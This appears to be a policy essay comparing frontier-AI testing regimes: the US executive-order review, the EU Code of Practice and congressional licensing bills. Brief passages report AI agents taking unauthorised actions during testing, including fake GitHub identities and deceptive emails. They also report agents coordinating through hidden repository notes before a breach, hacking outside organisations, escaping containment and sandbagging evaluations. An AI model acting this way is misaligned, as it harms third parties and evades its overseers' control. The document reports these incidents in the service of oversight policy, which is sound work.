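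Opposition to the secrecy came from both left and right. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on September 9, has 28 signatories, including the liberal Center for American Progress and the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accept that the government may need to keep parts of the framework secret, but want it to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. They also warn that a framework known only to the largest companies could help entrench them. The government still hadn't released the framework in mid-October, when Conner (2026) discussed it in *The Many Open Questions*.

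### The September accord and the auditors

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump on how they would control their own models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

In early October, the White House set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One of the task force's first actions was to tell AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

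The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
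| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the controls should, among other things, stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". The accord therefore covers the danger that a model could cause harm by itself, without any criminal asking it to. The executive order's benchmark doesn't cover this danger.

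But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Each company also hires its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards. The published commitments do not protect auditors from the conflicts of interest seen in some early AI audits.

### What testers can do in 30 days

Thirty days contain about 21 working days. For comparison:

| Time | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 1 week | Access that outside evaluators had to two Claude models in 2025 |
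| 13 days | Limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 20 working days | What the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations |
| Up to 30 days | Government access under the executive order |
| 2 months | Time before some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities came to light, according to one tester |
| Up to 90 days | Government access under the May draft |

Charnock and colleagues consider three weeks too short for designing new tests. A full 30 days is only a little longer, so government testers could run their existing tests properly and perhaps develop a few more. They would probably miss the kind of ability that the GPT-4 tester described, though they might have found it in 90 days.

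The number of staff also matters. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, testers would have about six models to review at once if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30. With the same number of testers, each model would get the same total hours of work. Extra weeks would help mainly with work that can't be rushed, such as inventing a test or running a trial in which people spend weeks learning a dangerous skill. For everything else, hiring more testers would help more than a longer review. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that CAISI has the resources to review every model that companies might submit.

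The government has reportedly told companies to submit models that are as close to launch-ready as possible. Officials are therefore more likely to test the same model the public gets, but they see it when the developer least wants to change it. If they find a serious problem on day 25, the company can add a filter, but retraining the model would probably mean missing the launch date.

Some testing will also take place after release, however long the pre-release window is. In July, UK AISI tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6, on hacking tasks with internet access and some safeguards turned off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. These included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute said that the 19 actions came from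 a few connected behaviours. Customers already had both models by the end of that month. US officials may have seen something similar in their own review and decided that it was acceptable, but they published nothing to show it.

A review just before launch also comes too late to prevent harm that begins inside the company. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face breach to early May, when AI agents working on tests of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents later used these notes to share tasks and partial methods of attack. The framework reportedly limits employees' access to a model while the government reviews it. This would reduce the risk for up to 30 days, but not during the months before the review, which is the period METR worries about.

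### Is a quick, secret review good enough?

Speed is the review's main advantage. Officials restricted GPT-5.6 before launch and cleared it within two weeks. A short review also limits what users lose if a model turns out to be safe. Delay harms safety as well as business, because software companies and hospitals can't use the new model to fix their security flaws in the meantime.

The review is also meant to burden few companies. When Trump signed the order, the White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Expert testers are scarce, so it is sensible to concentrate on the few models with the strongest hacking abilities. But the burden can be heavy for companies whose models are selected. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute expected the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's approach, which Trump had repealed.

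There are also good reasons for some secrecy. Criminals would learn from a published hacking benchmark what officials worry about most, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. These reasons justify hiding the test questions but not the rules of the review. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) draws a comparison with export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered the rules but kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy suggests doing the same for AI by publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review.

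De Mooy also wants every review to produce a written decision that the developer can appeal, and wants the model released by default if the review runs out of time. Default release would stop officials from extending a review indefinitely without giving a reason. It would also put pressure on them to finish, and similar pressure may have led to worse decisions at the FDA, so they would need a way to ask for more time when they found something alarming. The lack of an appeal is harder to defend than the lack of a default. Anthropic had strong technical arguments in June, but it had to make them in private negotiations with the officials who had shut its models down.

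Another criticism is that the order's benchmark measures only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify as a covered frontier model. The leaked reference to "national-security risk" may be broader, but nobody outside the review can tell. Cyberattacks were a reasonable place to start after Mythos Preview, and covering more dangers in the same 30 days would leave less time for each. Even so, the scope reflects which danger alarmed officials in April rather than a comparison of how much harm each danger could do.

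Favouritism is the most serious concern. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned on the day Trump signed the order that officials could "weaponize" it against companies they were fighting with, and named Anthropic as an example. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Ten days after Londoño's warning, Anthropic became the first company to lose its models.

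The order to withdraw Anthropic's models may still have been an honest mistake or a justified precaution. OpenAI, which had better relations with the government, also had to accept restrictions. But OpenAI got to negotiate before its launch, while Anthropic's customers lost a product they were already using. Officials may have treated the companies differently because Anthropic had refused to pause and OpenAI hadn't, or because they disliked Anthropic. If the government published its criteria and gave written reasons, Congress and the public could check which explanation is right. De Mooy reports that the administration instead told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, days after Trump signed the order.

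## The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union (EU) has published its rules for testing frontier models, whereas the US government has kept its own secret. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to do this. The Code explains what good testing involves in much more detail than California's law does. But each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and has to justify its decision to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules.

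### Which models need testing

The Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Roughly, this is the risk that the abilities of the most advanced models will cause large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument.

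The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include the model's abilities and how many people and businesses use it. Training compute works as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, and officials can correct it if a model trained with little compute turns out to be dangerous. A large number of users can also bring a model under the stricter rules, which never happens under the drug guideline.

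The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red teaming). The developer must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act doesn't specify how many tests to run or what result is good enough.

### Drafting the Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned these duties into ten commitments on safety and security. Its nine drafters were independent experts who chaired or vice-chaired three working groups. They included Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, who also worked on the papers by Ziosi and colleagues and by Koessler and colleagues, so it isn't surprising that the Code relies mainly on capability thresholds.

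Nearly 1,000 stakeholders, including academics, developers, governments and civil society groups, took part in the wider process, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The drafters collected comments through a survey and working group meetings, and AI developers also had their own workshops. The Code was due in May 2025 but came out on July 10.

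The drafters decided against numerical targets. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained no key performance indicators, and the drafters told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. They strengthened the reporting duties instead. One of the draft's 16 commitments for developers of systemic-risk models concerned independent outside assessment. When the drafters cut the number of commitments to ten, they moved outside testing to an appendix on model evaluations. Signatories still have to follow the appendix, so the move matters less than the exceptions in the appendix.

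### Who signed

By August 2025, the signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, complaining that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

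A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But signing doesn't prove compliance, and the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

### What the Code fixes and what it leaves open

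| Decision | What the Code requires | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Four specific dangers, and a search for others | Which others are serious enough to include |
| Acceptable risk | Measurable tiers for each of the four dangers | Where the tiers begin and which are acceptable |
| Safety margin | An "appropriate" margin | How large it is |
| Effort to draw out abilities | At least as much skill as likely attackers have | How skilled those attackers are |
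| Time | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests properly | How long that takes |
| Outside evaluators | At least some, with two exceptions | Whom to choose |

The Code's four dangers are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. This list limits which dangers a developer can ignore. OpenAI dropped manipulation from its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but both companies have to define tiers for these dangers if they follow the Code.

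The tiers must depend at least partly on a model's abilities, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds its current tier. These estimates should give the AI Office some warning of dangerous abilities, although they may be wrong.

A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but it can use words such as "moderate" or "critical", so two companies could use the same word for very different levels of danger. It must also leave a safety margin for imperfect tests, failing safeguards and abilities that improve after testing. A developer could choose a sixfold margin, as Anthropic did in 2023, or a much smaller one that it could justify.

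### How thorough the tests must be

Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities. They must give the model tools like those it will have when deployed, and try to stop it from deliberately underperforming on tests. Besides running a fixed set of tasks, they must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour.

The Code lists "large enough sample sizes" as one sign of a sound test but doesn't specify a number. A developer must send the AI Office all the relevant results, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Five samples can show officials what a test was like but reveal almost nothing about rare behaviour. Even if all five were harmless, the model could misbehave up to 45% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level.

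The Code requires that testers have enough time to design or adapt tests, debug and run them, and analyse the results. Samwald and colleagues gave "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. The same standard applies to the company's own testers and to outsiders. A developer could allow one week if it could show that a week was enough, perhaps because the test was routine and automated. It would have to describe the testers' resources in its report to the AI Office, so officials could challenge the decision.

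Twenty business days is about as long as the longest review under the US executive order, so it would be a useful minimum for routine work but leave little time to invent new tests.

The Code requires a testing team to have both technical skill and knowledge of the danger it is testing for. Suitable qualifications include a PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. Testers should also get access to the model's internals and to a version with as few safeguards as possible, where appropriate.

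### When outside evaluators can be left out

A signatory must appoint qualified independent evaluators unless its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or it has tried and failed to find any. It must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the signatory can rely on its own testing but must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

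The second exception could matter a lot. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. A company that didn't want outside assessors could also offer terms that none would accept. It would have to explain to the AI Office why it had found no one, but officials might struggle to tell whether it had searched seriously.

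Independence is another difficulty. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A small testing organisation that gets most of its income from one AI company would probably not qualify, however skilled its staff. In July 2026, the AI Office discussed with experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the feedback as positive, although participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence.

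After releasing a model, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to it for further research. Signatories can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, and they can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

### Lighter duties for similar models

The "similarly safe or safer" exception saves developers from repeating outside tests for every small update. To use it, a developer compares the new model with a reference model for each danger. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. It also must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen or have any known feature that would materially increase the risk.

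The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published. The developer must also know the reference model in detail, which in practice usually means having made it. A company therefore can't skip outside testing just because a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model.

This resembles the lower tiers of US environmental review. One problem, shared with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, is that the developer judges how much a new version differs from the old one. Another is that many small changes could add up, because the Code lets developers disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially increase the risk, and a similar model that has completed its own assessment can apparently become the reference for the next. A regulator could prevent this drift by requiring developers to compare each new model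 with the last one that outsiders tested.

### When the regulator sees the results

The AI Office doesn't approve models before release. A signatory has to finalise its framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, but it can submit its report on the model on the day of release. It can submit the full report up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

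This avoids the delays of drug approval, and officials don't have to finish a review in 30 days. But by the time they find that the testing was inadequate, people may have been using the model for weeks. Officials can still order the company to fix a model that runs on its own servers, but not copies that people have downloaded.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. For models already on the market in August 2025, enforcement begins in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff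 just before these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their special duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said officials wanted to know how much access developers gave outside evaluators and what they did with outside safety recommendations. A company that ignores such a request can eventually face a fine.

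In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. The incidents were the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The scientific panel contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says officials asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, and how they had changed their risk assessments as a result.

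It's unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, and lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that this exemption includes internal testing. If they are right, the Act does little about the danger METR describes, of a model causing harm before release. The best argument against them is that the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, refer to managing risks throughout a model's life. The Code follows this interpretation, and its signatories promise to assess risks during development. But the Code is only a way of complying with the Act, so the Commission may not be able to enforce a promise that goes beyond the Act.

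The AI Office is also clarifying some of the Code's vaguer terms. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for dividing responsibility for risk inside a company. Under the Code, the easiest way to comply is to give the executive who monitors risk no responsibility for research or products. That could help a company's testers get the time they ask for, since the executive supporting them wouldn't also be responsible for the launch.

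*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that critics think enforcement is too slow and has too few resources. The reported actions against developers have so far been requests for information, and four months is too short to judge whether tougher action will follow.

### Does justifying a limit make it stricter?

The main criticism of the Code is that companies still choose how much risk to accept. A developer decides where a dangerous tier begins, estimates its own model's risk and then decides whether that risk is acceptable. It has more freedom than Boeing had with the 737 MAX, because Boeing had to use the FAA's definitions.

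However, a company has to defend its choice to officials who can fine it. It must explain in detail why the risk is acceptable, what conditions would make it unacceptable, and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. The maximum fine is also much larger than California's. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, it would be about $300 million, nearly twice what the invented chatbot company would have spent on tests.

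This reply is convincing about the quality of testing. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art, so when one developer invents a better way to draw out a model's abilities, the AI Office can ask the others why they don't use it. Competition then raises the standard instead of lowering it, as happens under the clauses that let companies match a careless rival.

The reply is weaker for risk tolerance, because no similar process pushes companies toward a stricter limit. Suppose one company accepts a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of catastrophe and another accepts 1 in 100,000. Both could use excellent tests and explain their reasoning clearly. To reject the first company's limit, the AI Office would need its own view of how much risk is too much, and the Code doesn't provide one.

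Requiring a justification is still better than letting companies set a limit in private. It creates a record that officials can compare across companies, and it makes an indefensible limit harder to adopt. But most of the details go only to the AI Office. Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive information. The public may therefore never learn which limits the AI Office accepted.

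## Proposals for an expert body or a new regulator

The EU lets developers choose their own limits on risk and defend them to officials. Several American proposals from 2026 would instead have someone outside the company decide which safety tests a model must pass. They differ on whether the decision should belong to a panel of technical experts, a private verification firm or the government. None had become law by early December.

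Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported in July that the heads of three leading companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before public release. They also wanted bodies that could limit access to the most dangerous models. Their support makes a law more likely, but it is also a reason to look closely at who would control these bodies.

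### Hassabis's standards body

In a July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the US create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates Wall Street and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would provide most of the funding. Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that independent members would hold a majority on the board, which would include winners of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science.

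The body would make most of the decisions about testing. It would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model. The rules could cover models from any country, including downloadable models, which the White House framework apparently leaves out. The body would test for hacking ability, help with biological weapons, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. The body would update its tests, perhaps every three months at first, and drop those that had become too easy.

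Companies would at first volunteer their models for up to 30 days before release, as they do under the executive order. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

Companies would help develop the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them, even by accident, without making it any safer. However, a company that fails a secret test can't easily check whether the test was faulty. Publishing the methods and retired questions would help, as would letting a second group of experts review disputed results.

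The essay doesn't specify how many trials the body should run, who would appoint the board, or how dangerous a model could be and still pass.

It's also unclear who would supervise the body. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the SEC would. Fortune added that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to organisations like FINRA. That claim seems too strong, since Congress has approved similar arrangements for futures trading and horse racing. Congress would probably have to pass a law before an AI body could keep models off the market, and it could then choose a supervisor that knows more about AI than the SEC does.

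### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have mostly proposed giving the government itself more control. For example, an early bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have required developers of models above a compute threshold to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

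Interest in such proposals grew in September 2026. A bill that would have required 45 days' access to models did not pass the Senate. That period is more than twice the three weeks that Charnock and colleagues consider too short for designing new tests. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a separate plan, which would give the federal government that power but also override state AI laws. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

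By December, three bills proposed much of this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the largest role. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Testing before internal use would address METR's concern about harm before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

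SAFE would also let CAISI, the government's testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve or how much the company puts into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills but note that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. At the recent pace of six models every three months, companies would release about 36 in that time. The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, though.

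Of the three, only SAFE has sponsors from both parties: Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Maloy says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the bill gives companies clear rules and brings in outsiders to check their work. The sponsors released a draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Beyer had said in November that they were still asking experts for advice on it.

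Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. It would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private "independent verification organisations" would carry out the evaluations. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

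The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verification organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Representative Lori Trahan is sponsoring the revised version. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who worked on the original with her, hasn't formally joined it.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published principles rather than a bill. In the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), she proposes that NIST experts write measurable standards and that developers not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms it meets them. The standards would cover weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and AI agents that escape from secure test environments.

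| Proposal | Who sets the depth of testing | Who tests | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a model must pass |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator and the verifiers | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval |
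| FRONTIER Act | The verifier, under a plan the regulator has approved | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| Cantwell's principles | NIST | Independent auditors | Not specified, but a model must pass an audit |

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

### How independent verification would work

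The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires an organisation that wants to be a verifier to apply for a licence and explain which benchmarks and methods it would use. An Under Secretary of Commerce then decides whether the plan is adequate and whether the organisation is independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts can advise on these decisions.

A developer hires one of the licensed verifiers and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier decides how often to report, but must do so at least once every six months, and sends each report to the developer and the regulator at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within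 72 hours.

The verifier decides how deep the testing goes, subject to any minimum the regulator sets. The company can release a model without waiting for a report, but the verifier must report within seven days if it concludes that new information invalidates an earlier finding of adequate safety. The verifier also assesses the company's internal use of its models.

Only a "very large" developer needs a verifier. To qualify as one, a developer must, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The regulator can raise these thresholds and the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but can't lower them. A smaller company that found a cheap way to build an equally dangerous model would therefore escape verification unless legislators passed a new law.

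Fathom, an organisation that advocates this kind of system, argues that competing verifiers will keep improving their methods. The regulator would license a method and could withdraw the licence when the method became obsolete.

### What technical experts can settle

Experts are well placed to decide how to test a model for a dangerous ability, including how many attempts and which tools it should get. The answers change as models improve, and a specialist body could update them much faster than Congress.

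The pass mark is harder to justify on technical grounds. Drug regulators and companies chose to test 1,500 patients partly by judging which harms they could tolerate missing, and an AI standards body would have to make similar judgements. Hassabis writes that technologists alone shouldn't decide what values people want to live by, but he leaves that question until after the technical problems are solved. The body he proposes, like NIST's experts under Cantwell's plan, would face a version of the question as soon as it had to decide whether a model with a small chance of causing a catastrophe could pass.

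FRONTIER at least tries to define the acceptable level of risk. Under its test, a developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large both are. This could permit a lot of danger. On a simple reading, a model that would save 10,000 lives a year through better medicine would pass even if it had a 1-in-100 chance each year of killing 900,000 people, because the expected loss is 9,000 lives a year. That chance is 100 times higher than the most lenient tolerance that Anderson-Samways and colleagues found for events that kill at least 1,000 people.

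The definition also requires the verifier to estimate the benefits. An organisation that is good at measuring hacking ability has no special skill in predicting medical progress, let alone in deciding how many deaths that progress is worth.

### Whether paid auditors stay honest

Under FRONTIER, the developer chooses and pays its verifier. The best evidence about this arrangement comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan report a two-year experiment on 473 plants in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

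About half of the plants continued to hire their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the result wasn't due only to hiring better people.

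The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Gujarat's environmental regulator was also weaker than an American one is likely to be, and AI verifiers would get more public attention. Still, the gap between 7% and 59% is so large that relying on verifiers' professional pride would be unwise.

FRONTIER has some protections that the old Gujarat system lacked. The regulator can demand an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, which resembles the repeat measurements. The bill also calls for rules on conflicts of interest, and the government's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent. But the developer still chooses the verifier, so a verifier that wants more business has a reason not to upset its client, and competition could favour the most agreeable verifiers over the most accurate ones.

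The threat of losing a licence may not be enough to prevent this, because catastrophes are rare. If a lax verifier approved safeguards that left a 2% annual chance of catastrophe, the chance of ten years without one would be about 82%. The regulator would have to repeat some of the tests itself to find out that the verifier was lax.

Lawsuits wouldn't help much either. FRONTIER protects licensed verifiers from being sued over a catastrophe unless it killed or seriously injured someone and the plaintiff can prove wilful misconduct. Few organisations would take the job without some protection, since a single disaster could bankrupt them, but this rule would protect even careless verifiers.

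The Gujarat reforms would be fairly easy to copy. Developers could pay into a central fund, and the regulator could assign verifiers and check a random sample of their work. Hassabis's body would be better than FRONTIER in this respect, because the companies would fund the organisation as a whole and none could choose its own examiner.

Random assignment works best with many auditors, though, and only a handful of organisations can test frontier models well. Checking their work would also be harder than repeating a smoke measurement. OpenAI and UK AISI got very different results for GPT-6 Astra because they tested it in different situations, so a disagreement between two evaluators wouldn't prove that either was dishonest.

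### The risk of capture

A body can lose its independence even if no company pays it directly. Most people who understand frontier models have worked for an AI company or might like to. The body Hassabis proposes would need their skills and would develop its first tests with the companies' help. If a few companies provided most of its money, it could find it hard to ignore a large funder's threat to leave. A compulsory fee set by law would reduce this danger.

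Government evaluators wouldn't depend on the companies for their salaries, but they might hope to work for them later. Those who worked inside a company every day might also come to see problems the way the company does. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, as would a waiting period before they could join a company they had tested.

The government may have its own financial interest in a model's release, because it would lose money by blocking the best model of a company it partly owned. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Gary Marcus notes that the US government has considered taking a stake in AI companies, and he welcomes the independent experts in Hassabis's plan for this reason.

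### Objections to licensing

Requiring approval before every release could cause long delays. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examines an earlier blueprint for regulation, warns that the strength of such a requirement depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new model. An understaffed agency would have to delay safe models or approve models without reviewing them properly. The institute adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from nothing. This is a good argument for SAFE's approach if Congress pays for enough testers.

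Supporters of licensing can reply that a deadline would limit the delay, and that avoiding a disaster is worth waiting a few weeks. If the deadline passes without a decision, releasing the model by default, as De Mooy suggests, seems right for most models, but a model that has already shown a very dangerous ability should stay blocked.

Political misuse is a more serious objection. The Commerce Secretary would hold the power to block models under SAFE and FRONTIER, and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June with a letter that gave no details. Under FRONTIER, an emergency order would have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the restrictions. A final order would also have to give written reasons and the facts behind them, and explain how the company could fix the problem, if it could. These rules would have helped Anthropic. But the Secretary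 could still overrule the department's own AI experts, because the bill requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary but not to get the Under Secretary's agreement.

A licence gives officials more room for favouritism than an emergency power does, because they can hurt a company by delaying its application. But officials already have this kind of power, and a law with the safeguards De Mooy proposes could leave a company better protected than it is today, even if the law made approval compulsory.

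Licensing can also protect large companies from competition, since they can most easily afford the lawyers and tests. FRONTIER avoids most of this by exempting smaller developers from verification, and Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier. The leading companies could also shape the tests around their own products. Hassabis wants assessments to check that models produce reasoning that people can read. This is valuable for safety, but a newcomer whose model reasoned differently might be unable to comply even if it had another good method of monitoring. The tests should therefore allow a developer to show that an alternative works as well.

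### Constitutional limits

American courts are suspicious of laws that require permission to publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that the government couldn't require a licence to publish encryption source code online, because the code was a form of speech and the rules gave officials too much discretion. The court later withdrew the ruling so that more judges could hear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the courts never settled the question.

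A developer could make a similar argument about publishing a downloadable model. The government could reply that it was regulating what the model does, such as breaking into computers, and not any opinion it expresses. This reply would be stronger for a test of hacking ability than for a test of whether a model manipulates people, because the second test would require officials to judge what the model says.

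Even where the government may license speech, it must use a fair procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system, holding that a censor must decide quickly and must go to court to justify any ban. An AI licensing law would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it included the same protections, although a judge might struggle to review a classified test within a few weeks.

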